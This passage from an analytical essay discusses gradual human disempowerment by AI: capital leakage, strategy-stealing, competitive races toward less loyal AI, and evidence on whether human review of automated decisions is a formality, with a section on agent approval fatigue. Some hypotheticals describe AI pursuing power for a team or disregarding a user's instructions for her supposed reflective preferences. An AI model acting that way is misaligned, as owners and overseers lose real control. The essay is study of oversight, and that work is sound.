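On this view, people would lose their jobs and make few decisions themselves, but they would still have control if their agents changed course when told to.

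### What happened to Britain's landowners

The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that owners of capital would keep control, because the landed aristocracy did not. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital in Europe and ran its governments. Within two centuries they had lost their dominance in every country that industrialised, sometimes without violence, even though they had seemed ideally placed to own the new industries, which needed enormous investment.

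Millidge argues that owning the old kind of capital does little to prepare people to choose the new kind. For example, a landowner who could judge a farm might not know how to judge a cotton mill. Buying a little of everything would not have solved this, because the fastest growth came from new firms, many of which funded their growth from profits instead of selling shares to outsiders. Index funds today similarly miss most start-ups, because they hold companies listed on stock exchanges.

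Owners also leave some of the gains to other people because they can't tell in advance who will succeed. A landlord who knows what a field yields can charge nearly all of the profit as rent. But suppose he rents sites to 20 industrialists, of whom 19 will each make £100 a year and one will make £1,000, and he can't tell which. He would find only one tenant at £1,000, but at £100 he finds all 20 and earns £2,000, so he charges £100. The successful industrialist keeps £900 a year, almost a third of the sites' total profit, and can soon buy land of his own.

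Finally, Millidge notes that shareholders have little say in how managers run a company, as Berle and Means found. AI managers would be faster and better informed than human ones, so shareholders would find them even harder to supervise.

Britain's history fits this account only partly. Thomas Piketty estimates that farmland made up nearly two-thirds of British wealth in the early eighteenth century and less than 2% three centuries later. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, said the aristocracy mostly missed out on the new wealth and, as far as he understood, ended up slightly poorer. But landowners profited from industry for a long time. They owned the coal under their fields and the ground that towns spread over, and some of them built canals and docks. Farm rents roughly doubled between 1790 and 1815. The historian W. D.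 Rubinstein, who studied the estates rich people left at death, concluded that more than half of Britain's wealthiest men were landowners until about 1880, when the country had been industrialising for a century.

Landowners' incomes fell when railways and steamships brought cheap grain from North America. The price of wheat dropped by about 60% between 1877 and 1894, and farm rents by roughly a quarter.

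Britain's landowners lost political control mainly through changes in the law. The secret ballot of 1872 stopped landlords from checking how their tenants voted, and in 1884 most male farm workers gained the vote. The House of Lords, where landed families were still strong, could reject any bill. In 1909 it rejected a budget that raised taxes on land and high incomes, by 350 votes to 75. The Liberal government fought two elections over the issue, and the King agreed to create enough new lords to outvote the old ones. In August 1911 the Lords passed the Parliament Act by 131 votes to 114. The act ended their veto over budgets and let them delay most other bills for only about two years. The top rate of tax on inheritances rose from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1919 and 80% in 1949.

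The Parliament Act shows that owning most of a country's capital may not protect people whom others can outvote and tax. But the Act openly abolished a right, so it is not a case of people losing control while their rights stayed the same. The landowners also lost out to other people, who could already own property and were gaining the vote, whereas AI systems cannot currently own property or vote.

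Several readers of Millidge's essay objected that the heirs of the nobility are still rich. Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry owned about 30% of England. The Grosvenor family, which acquired fields west of London by marriage in 1677, still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia and has a fortune of roughly £10 billion. Other readers replied that we notice the families who stayed rich and forget the rest, including the Russian landowners who lost everything after 1917.

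Even the Grosvenors' fortune is less than a thousandth of British household wealth. Millidge expects that most people will similarly live better than today's billionaires while humanity's share of the economy shrinks towards zero. So the heirs' comfort is evidence against absolute disempowerment, but not against relative disempowerment.

Another commenter made a more serious objection, that the aristocrats had no loyal agents. If they had owned 80% of the capital, the equivalent of aligned AI would have been 80% of the industrialists and workers devoting themselves entirely to making aristocrats richer. The successful industrialist in the example would then have handed over the £900, so the landlord would have had nothing to fear from him.

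### How could the owners' share fall?

Suppose that people own everything today, but their wealth grows by 5% a year while the whole economy grows by 20%. After 20 years they are 2.7 times as rich, and the economy is 38 times as large. Their share is

(1.05 ÷ 1.20)²⁰ ≈ 0.07

or about 7%. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a similar outcome, in which advanced AI respects people's property but builds up physical capital of its own. The human share of the economy gradually vanishes although nobody takes anything from anyone.

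However, people who own everything also own the firms that are growing by 20%. In the first year, an economy worth 100 grows to 120 while people's wealth grows to only 105, so three-quarters of the new wealth must have gone to owners who aren't human. The table shows what happens if a smaller share of the growth in people's assets goes to such owners, who then earn 20% on it.

| Part of the growth that leaks | Yearly growth of people's wealth | People's share after 20 years |
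|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.8% | 97% |
| 10% | 18% | 71% |
| 50% | 10% | 18% |
| 75% | 5% | 7% |

Millidge is right that even a 1% leak compounds, but at that rate people would take more than 400 years to lose half their share. Millidge thinks the real leak would be much larger, since existing owners probably capture less than half of the value that new industries create.

In the Industrial Revolution, the rest of the value went to other people. For it to go to AI systems, they would have to be able to keep what they earn. Governments might grant them property rights, or people might give them money out of affection. Davidson doesn't see why competition would force anyone to do either. An owner who wants to keep up with rivals can let an AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits.

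Spending too much wouldn't transfer wealth to AI systems either, as long as people own the firms that receive the money. Someone who spends all their income on holidays makes the owners of the travel company richer.

People could also lose control while their measured share of the wealth stayed at 100%. An AI-run company might ignore its shareholders' votes and reinvest all its profits in projects they never chose. Its accounts would still show that people owned everything. Kulveit compares this to the taxes Britain collects in the King's name. The growth calculation wouldn't show this loss, because it measures only who owns the wealth.

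A small leak of wealth to AI systems becomes more dangerous if they get better returns than people do. If AI systems started with 1% of all wealth and it grew by 30% a year, while people's 99% grew by 20%, the AI systems would own more than people after about 57 years. Loyal agents are supposed to prevent this by earning people the same returns that AI systems earn for themselves.

### Can a loyal agent match any rival?

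Christiano named this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that whatever an AI system with its own aims might do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much. The name comes from a mathematical argument that the second player in certain games can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it instead.

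Suppose an AI system with no owner has £1 million and discovers that buying power stations will double its money in three years. A pension fund with £1 million and an equally capable AI representative can discover this and buy them too. Both double their money, so the AI system ends up no richer than the fund. The fund doesn't have to know yet what it wants the money for, because Christiano is concerned with flexible influence, which people can use later for whatever they turn out to want.

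Wei Dai, a researcher who commented on the essay, suggested treating the assumption as a goal. Christiano explained that he had made it for the sake of argument. The assumption therefore can't show by itself that people would keep their influence, but it helps identify what could go wrong.

For one thing, the fund's members have bodies, so a war or an engineered disease could kill them and leave the rival's computers running. Greenblatt accepts that some technologies favour the attacker, but is optimistic that very capable AI would provide good defences within a year or two. Keeping people alive would also be cheap. Greenblatt estimates that feeding everyone costs about 1% of what the world economy produces, and that share would fall as the economy grew.

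Duvenaud imagines monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some have completely loyal human representatives. Companies and the government keep bidding for the land. Even monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent. But if a monkey's fund grew as fast as the city's economy, the monkey could keep up with the bidding. Duvenaud's story depends on the representatives being worse at making money than other humans, and the dispute is over whether loyal AI agents would have the same disadvantage.

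Dai mainly worries that people make mistakes. Suppose a saver tells her AI agent to invest only in businesses she understands. If it obeys, she falls behind a rival that buys whatever will grow fastest. If it ignores her, she isn't really in charge. Christiano answered that the agent should serve the preferences she would have after reflection. She probably cares more about staying rich and in control than about understanding each business, so the agent should invest more widely and make sure she can still direct the profits.

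This makes the agent more competitive, but it leaves the saver less able to tell whether the agent is loyal, because she would see it disregard her instructions either way. Christiano also worries that some people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

### Whom would the government's AI serve?

Kulveit's first reply is that most powerful AI systems would belong to organisations rather than individuals, so the person nominally in charge could no more direct them than the King can direct his tax officials. Presidents and chief executives are already in a similar position. They get status and some freedom to pursue their own aims, but they keep their jobs by doing roughly what the organisation requires.

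Kulveit thinks the United States would have two options. It could align the government's AI systems to the president personally, but that would make the country a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would resist. Or it could align them to the state as a whole, but then no particular person could direct them, and people would only approve their decisions as a formality.

Davidson asks why the heads of government wouldn't notice this and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that really served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting citizens. Greenblatt makes a similar point about companies. Shareholders and directors want to keep their power, so they would be foolish to put an AI in charge that followed a mission statement instead of their instructions. They could also ask an AI adviser whether a proposed arrangement would leave them powerless.

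Kulveit asks who could act on the adviser's answer. He imagines an AI politely confirming that its user is losing influence and that only a massive reform of the government would help. The AI then explains that it can't discuss how to destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and other AI systems are monitoring it, and offers mental health tips instead.

Davidson's question is hard to answer when one person has the legal power to change the AI's instructions. A founder with most of the votes in a company could probably change them in an afternoon. Kulveit's point is stronger for governments, which deliberately prevent any one person from making such a change alone.

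But a prime minister who can't direct the tax office's AI on their own hasn't necessarily lost any control, because parliament sets taxes. If parliament votes to halve the duty on wine and the AI charges the new rate, parliament is in control. Everyone would lose control only if there were no group whose orders the AI would follow, or if the people in that group couldn't agree. Kulveit gives good reasons to expect heads of government to have little personal control, but weaker reasons to expect parliaments to have none.

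### Would loyal agents stop a race?

Duvenaud thinks good advice could fail because everyone has to act on it together. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he cites the First World War, which many people saw coming and couldn't prevent. He also mentions companies that become more bureaucratic as they age, although everyone knows this happens.

Better advisers might make agreement easier. Duvenaud doesn't rule this out, and regards it as the main open question. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with a highly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or each might try to be the first to commit to a position it couldn't back down from. A state with a weaker diplomat might also reject any complicated deal for fear of a trap.

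Davidson is more optimistic, because only a few countries and companies are leading in AI. The few dozen people who run them deal with one another repeatedly, so they have a reason to keep their promises. David Krueger, another of Kulveit's co-authors, replies that even a small group may fail to agree on how to divide the benefits. For example, two companies that could save £20 million between them by slowing down won't reach a deal if each insists on £12 million of it.

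Krueger also describes two teams, each made up of people and AI, that compete for power. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The other gives the same order but adds that its people must stay in charge. Krueger predicts that the first team will win and that its people will no longer be in control.

Greenblatt replies that a loyal AI could pursue power the same way its rival does, then hand the results to its owners. The owners would need to put in effort once to make their AI loyal and keep themselves safe, and little after that. Krueger expects the effort to continue, because checking that an AI is loyal may always take time that a less careful rival would save.

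A loss that recurs every year matters much more than one that happens once. Suppose two teams start with equal resources. If the careful team loses 10% once, it ends up with 47% of the total. If it falls another 10% behind the other team every year, it has 11% of the total after 20 years.

Owners might also knowingly risk losing control. Krueger imagines an AI telling its owner that it can build a successor that would beat all competitors but has only a 90% chance of being loyal. Someone who would otherwise go out of business may well accept. If the owner accepts seven such offers and the risks are independent, the chance that the AI is still loyal at the end is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Krueger also expects some people to agree to let their AI eventually do as it pleases if they get a century of wealth and power first.

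These replies change what "aligned" covers. Davidson had asked for a case in which everyone loses control although the AI is aligned. In Krueger's cases, people know how to make AI loyal but choose a less reliable system because they are competing. If this happened often, solving the technical problem of alignment would not be enough to keep people in control. But owners would then no longer have the loyal agents that the original reply assumed.

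### Legal limits on loyal agents

Duvenaud pointed out in 2025 that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. An AI adviser wouldn't have helped, because rules meant to protect inexperienced investors kept them out of private companies, and the companies had reasons not to sell shares to the public. Even a perfectly loyal agent can therefore earn less than its rivals if its client isn't rich enough to qualify for the same investments.

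Another commenter replied that AI systems would face at least the same restrictions, so the rules give them no advantage over people. That seems right, and it means the rules mostly favour rich people over everyone else.

A state might also limit what people's agents can do. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that everyone agrees AI shouldn't help people build bombs, but that governments may also object to an AI that is very good at organising protests against them. Governments might keep fully loyal systems for themselves and allow citizens only weaker ones, which would be faithful in most matters but wouldn't help people resist the government.

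Property rights depend on the state to enforce them. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does now. Duvenaud answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry. If nobody could earn wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position. He told Wiblin that human owners might resemble a useless head of state in an economy they didn't understand, but said he had no decisive argument against the possibility that people could collect a small income from that economy forever.

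### Would good advice help people who don't want it?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that does what its users want won't give them wisdom they lack. For example, Hugo Chávez, as president of Venezuela, could have consulted some of the world's best economists. They would have warned him that price controls would do harm, but he either didn't ask or didn't listen. Byrnes sees no reason to think he would have treated an AI differently. People with strong religious beliefs may likewise avoid any AI known for changing users' minds, and people who enjoy flattery may choose an AI that flatters them.

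Byrnes also sets out the case against this view. People don't want to end up poor or powerless, so they have a strong reason to ask what will happen and what they can do about it. But they also want to keep their beliefs and avoid unpleasant thoughts, and an AI can serve those wishes faithfully while its user heads for disaster. Its makers could instead design it to make people wiser, but then it would steer them towards conclusions its makers had chosen.

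Kulveit adds that culture shapes what people want. People with almost no money can influence the opinions of billionaires through anonymous social media accounts. If AI systems produced most of what people read and watched, a loyal agent might carry out wishes that other AI systems had encouraged. Davidson replies that people would own those systems too, and that others would notice who was doing badly and copy those who were doing well.

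Powerful people do ignore good advice, as Chávez did, but they don't all ignore it at once. An owner who rejects sound advice will usually lose money to another human owner who accepts it. Humanity as a whole would lose control in the way Byrnes argues only if nearly everyone made the same mistake, or if the wisest owners were too few to matter.

### Control by AI systems, by a few people or by many

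The two sides often argue about different outcomes. Control could pass to AI systems, so that no person could change what happens. It could pass to a few people who own or command the AI. Or it could remain spread across most of the population.

| Outcome | Arguments that support it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems gain control | Millidge on leakage, Kulveit on institutions, Krueger on competition | AI systems keep wealth of their own, or nobody can redirect them |
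| A few people gain control | Davidson on ownership, Duvenaud on limits to investing | AI obeys its owners, and ownership is concentrated |
| Control stays broad | Greenblatt on cheap, loyal representatives | Most people own a substantial share and can enforce their rights |

Greenblatt's argument is about how well people keep the share of wealth they already have. If strategy-stealing works perfectly, someone with 1% of all wealth keeps 1%, and someone with nothing still has nothing. Greenblatt says the typical person shouldn't find the argument reassuring.

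In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel examine how unequal the shares would be. They use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. The US coefficient is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. Much of what poorer families own is housing, which would do little to produce AI, robots or energy.

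If machines did all the work, income would come from capital alone. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might then settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved the same proportion of their income and earned the same return. The highest figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Inequality would keep growing if the rich saved a larger share of their income or earned higher returns.

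Some evidence suggests that wealthy people do invest better. Gocmen, Martínez-Toledano and Mittal (2026), in *Private Capital Markets and Inequality*, found that wealthy Americans' share of early-stage funding tripled between 2004 and 2022. In their simulations, the unusually high returns on these investments explain 26% of the growth in the wealth share of the richest 0.5% between 2010 and 2022. The study covers a period before AI could replace many workers, so it shows how access to private companies can increase inequality but not how large the effect would be later.

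Trammell and Patel also draw the opposite conclusion from Millidge about new firms. Today the founders and early employees of successful companies often become rich, which reduces old fortunes' share of total wealth. If AI systems founded the companies instead, the founders' share would also go to whoever owned those systems, and old fortunes would become more secure than ever. Both predictions depend on who owns the founders. The aristocrats in Millidge's example couldn't own the industrialists who overtook them, but today's rich could own the AI systems that found new companies, provided those systems remain property.

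*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* likewise argues that AI able to replace workers would strengthen those who already have power and weaken society's reasons to care about everyone else. Kulveit's side and Davidson partly agree on this point. Davidson guesses that everyone losing control despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He offers no calculation, but based on the arguments, a concentration of power does seem more likely than a loss of control by everyone, as long as AI stays loyal to its owners.

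Rule by a few owners might differ little from rule by AI systems for people with no capital, who couldn't change what happened in either case. But who rules affects whether the loss of control could be reversed. A small group of owners might quarrel, change their minds or share what they have, and nobody knows whether AI systems would do any of these.

Giving everyone an income wouldn't be enough to keep control widely shared. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) distinguish between receiving money from capital and controlling it. With a basic income, citizens can influence companies only by voting for politicians who regulate them. If the state holds company shares through a national fund, it can also vote as a shareholder on the citizens' behalf. Citizens who own the shares themselves can vote directly and still receive dividends if the company moves abroad.

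As an extreme case, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen a device that could switch off some of the machines. Citizens could then withdraw capital much as strikers withdraw their labour, which would restore some of the leverage they had lost as workers. The device would also let a careless or malicious person shut down a power station. A government would have to be willing to give its citizens this leverage, and it has most reason to do so while it still needs their work.

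## Is human approval of AI decisions already a formality?

Another reply to the argument that people could lose control to AI is that a person will still have to approve each important decision. This requirement protects human control only if the person could realistically say no, which the pump firm's board cannot. In studies of several groups of people who had the right to overrule a machine, some groups hardly ever did, some caught real mistakes by doing so, and some made the results worse.

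### Job centres and a child-welfare hotline

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups. It added up points for the answers to 24 questions, such as the person's age and why they had registered. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that a high score was taken to mean that someone was hard to employ, and that women got an extra point for being women. Anyone with more than 59 points went into the third group and in practice lost access to most training and job schemes. This may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year.

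Staff could change the profile the computer chose, but they accepted it in 99.4% of cases, according to a 2015 report cited by Delobelle, Scott and colleagues in *Time to Question if We Should*.

Counsellors accepted the software's profiles because they mostly lacked the time to consider each case and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change, not because they thought the software was good. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the EU's data protection supervisor. The software also recorded every change. Delobelle and colleagues note that counsellors accepted profiles even when they knew the profiles were wrong. This was rubber-stamping.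 There is no good evidence on whether the few changes counsellors did make helped anyone.

Staff may have had more influence than the 99.4% suggests, because they also entered the answers and could change the outcome without overruling the computer. Suppose a man scores 61 points, four of them for saying that he registered mainly to get health insurance. If the clerk instead records that he mainly wants help finding work, which scores nothing, he has 57 points, which puts him in the second profile. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff used the system very differently from one office to another, and sometimes adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same software, found that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology all affected how well staff could oversee it.

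The clerks had little control over the profiles, but other Polish institutions still controlled the software. In 2018 the constitutional court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the software used, and the government scrapped it in 2019.

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were much more willing to disagree with a computer. They decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has given most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. It marked the most worrying cases as "mandatory", so a call worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation.

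The county later discovered that a fault had fed the software wrong information, so some of the scores were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to test whether staff could tell when a score was wrong. Staff declined to investigate 34% of all the cases marked mandatory, and 43% of those marked only because of the fault.

They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, because social workers went on to offer services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

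A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the software should have displayed, which doesn't prove that a child was safe or in danger. Most of the errors were also small. Still, experienced staff in the study corrected the software in real cases, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to do so.

It probably helped that they had heard the call, could look up the family's records themselves, and had done the job before the software arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

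### When overruling makes things worse

Caseworkers at Sweden's public employment service decide whether an unemployed person gets a place on a support programme or looks for work alone. Software recommends one or the other. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) studied 130,705 of these decisions from 2022 and found that caseworkers departed from the recommendation in 13.5% of them. The booking system in effect assigned people to caseworkers at random, so Rambjer could estimate what would have happened if the caseworkers had always followed the software.

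The service wanted to give places to those least likely to find a job without help. If caseworkers chose well, most of the people they left to search alone should have found work. The share of these people who found full-time work within six months was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if caseworkers had followed the software's recommendations. Only a fifth of caseworkers did better than the software on this measure. People whose caseworkers departed from the recommendations more often were less likely to find work overall.

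The software predicted correctly only 68% of the time, compared with 57% for random guessing, and the service replaced it with a new version in 2023. Some caseworkers may also have had other aims. For example, the software recommended places to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, and caseworkers partly corrected this by giving more places to people born in Sweden. But those people then found fewer jobs, and immigrants did no better or worse.

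The Swedish caseworkers therefore had more control than the Polish clerks, but by Rambjer's measures they used it badly, so people can have real control over a decision and still decide worse than a machine.

Laws often assume that human approval is more than a formality. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, others require that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human involvement.

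Green argues that policies requiring human oversight of automated decisions don't reliably protect people. An agency can satisfy a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone click a button. Officials with real discretion often misjudge when to overrule the machine. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. The policies that call for meaningful involvement don't define it, and explaining a machine's advice can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

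Experiments support much of this. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were correct 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to 45%. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than discriminatory ones.

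Green also worries that oversight rules can do harm. Because a person will check the results, an agency may buy software it wouldn't otherwise trust, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. This is a good reason not to use human review as an excuse for bad software. But the claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong, as the Allegheny study shows. People seem to do better when they have their own information, know the job and don't get into trouble for disagreeing with the software.

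### Approving what AI agents do

Many programmers now give work to AI agents, which ask them to approve the steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that approving requests can become a habit. On most of its paid plans, the default is now "auto mode", in which an AI model checks each action in the user's place and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic reports that auto mode did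 at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested.

If so, removing the human check did not make the work less safe. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to remove it, since its customers get more done when the agent doesn't stop to ask. Users can turn the approval requests back on, so they can revoke this delegation, as long as they could recognize a dangerous command.

People who approve fewer steps may still be paying attention. In an earlier Anthropic study, summarised by jc-aiwiki, new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it at least 750 times did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped checking every step and started watching for problems. Some of the difference could also arise because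 people who disliked the tool probably stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions.

Programmers also have to decide whether to accept the code itself. In a survey that the software company Sonar published in January 2026, 96% of developers said they didn't fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. But in a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers working on projects they knew well accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Their review was not a formality, but it took time, and they worked 19% longer with AI than without it. The AI tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so programmers had more to reject.

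Outside programming, people often ask an AI what to think or do, and nobody requires them to approve anything. In a study Anthropic published in January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, used an AI model to assess 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They found that about one conversation in 1,300 posed a severe risk of leaving the user with false beliefs, one in 2,100 of leaving them with value judgements that weren't their own, and one in 6,000 of leading them to act in ways that didn't fit their values.

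These shares are small, but a service with 10 million conversations a day would have more than 7,000 a day with a severe risk of false beliefs. Users also rated the risky conversations more highly than others, so a company that trained its AI to please users could make the problem worse. But the study mostly measured the potential for harm, because the researchers could rarely see what people did afterwards.

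More jobs may come to consist of supervising machines. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence*, an April 2026 MIT report on more than 20 companies found that where they had introduced AI, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand. The report found no consistent change in the skills workers needed. This is evidence that supervision is becoming more common, but it doesn't show that people are doing it badly.

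### Losing the skills that reviewers need

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that a company installs a machine because it does a job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. The operator also gets less practice at the job. In August 2026 Margaret Mitchell and two colleagues raised the same concern about AI agents, according to EconoTimes.

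Some evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel that could become cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors detected at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced, but in only 22.4% of those they examined without it afterwards. The doctors may have become less attentive or less skilled, but the researchers didn't assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could also explain some of the fall.

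Experiments have mostly tested whether people learn new skills, rather than whether they lose old ones. In a study Anthropic published in 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn to use unfamiliar programming tools. Those who could use AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who couldn't, and they didn't finish the work significantly faster. Some who asked the AI to explain things, instead of only having it write code, did well on the quiz.

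Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found something similar among nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than other pupils, but scored 17% lower when they later took an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers did not lower exam scores. So AI doesn't have to prevent people from learning, but it easily can if they use it to avoid the work.

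This could matter more for future reviewers than for today's, many of whom learned their jobs without AI.

The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under its experimental rules for 2027, an author must therefore explain each paper in a video. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and submissions are public and named. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

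An author's name on a paper is a kind of approval, and the video tests whether the author understood what they were approving. An author could still pass by rehearsing an explanation that an AI wrote. The video also doesn't test whether the proof is correct. A computer may be able to check that, and a proof can be correct even if none of its authors can explain it. The rules haven't kept submissions down so far. The public list had 1,665 in November 2026, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years.

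### Where the law draws the line

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but even then they can contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

The word "solely" creates a loophole. A bank could let software reject loan applications and pay an employee to press "confirm" on each one. The official guidance tries to close it by saying that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

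The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the bank a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise the woman might not have been able to get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would have made no decision to explain and the bank might not have been able to explain the score.

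So the Court looked at what determined the outcome, not just at who signed, which is close to the distinction between formal authority and de facto control. But the Court didn't say how often a bank has to follow a score before it counts as drawing strongly on it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it, and must be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The Act separately requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

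These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices. The Polish software might not have been covered anyway, because it only added up points that officials had chosen, and the Act isn't meant to cover software that just follows rules written by people.

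Article 14 would have given the Polish clerks a right they already had on paper. Its effect will depend on whether anyone checks that reviewers can and do catch mistakes. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuously and rigorously assessing how effective human control is, and warns that without such assessment, human oversight could even make things worse for the people affected.

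### Is the reviewer idle, or is the machine right?

Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, software that estimates the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, according to an audit that EDPS cites. The officers may have accepted the recommendations without thinking, or they may have thought carefully and usually agreed. Both could be partly true, because a reviewer has less reason to check a machine that is usually right, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

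How often a reviewer overrules a machine depends on three things. If the machine is wrong in a share *q* of cases, and the reviewer rejects a share *c* of its wrong decisions and a share *f* of its correct ones, the overrule rate is

*qc* + (1 − *q*)*f*

Three invented reviewers show how little this rate reveals. Each makes yes-or-no decisions and overrules the machine 3% of the time.

| Reviewer | Machine's errors (*q*) | Errors caught (*c*) | Correct decisions rejected (*f*) | Final decisions that are wrong |
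|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a good machine | 3% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Inattentive, with a bad machine | 30% | 10% | 0% | 27% |
| Picks cases at random | 3% | 3% | 3% | 5.8% |

The reviewer who picks at random nearly doubles the number of errors. A rule requiring people to overrule the machine more often would make this reviewer worse. Discussing guidance that treats frequent agreement as a sign of automation, Green similarly argues that if software needs a lot of overruling, its owner should fix it or stop using it.

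A better way to find out is to plant errors. Suppose a benefits office slips 50 wrong recommendations into a reviewer's normal work, and stops any that the reviewer approves before they take effect. It also includes some cases that it knows the machine got right, and the reviewer wrongly rejects 1% of these. The overrule rate on ordinary cases is 3%. If the reviewer catches 30 of the 50 planted errors, *c* is about 60%, and the machine's own error rate must be

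*q* = (0.03 − 0.01) ÷ (0.60 − 0.01) ≈ 3.4%

If the reviewer catches only five, *c* is 10% and *q* is about 22%. The office would then know that the machine was making a lot of errors and the reviewer was missing most of them. With only 50 planted errors, these estimates are rough. Even the 60% figure could easily be off by 14 percentage points in either direction.

Airport scanners sometimes add a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then tell the screener whether they spotted it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends this method to keep people alert, and it also shows who is missing things. Anthropic could test Claude Code users in a similar way, with their consent, by occasionally asking them to approve a harmful command that wouldn't really run.

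Planted errors have to resemble real ones. A screener who spots every fake gun may still miss a new kind of bomb, and an office can't plant mistakes that nobody there has thought of. In areas like child welfare, where the right decision may never become clear, an office could instead feed the software wrong information about a family, as happened through a fault in Allegheny, and see whether staff notice. The office would have to correct the record before anyone acted on it.

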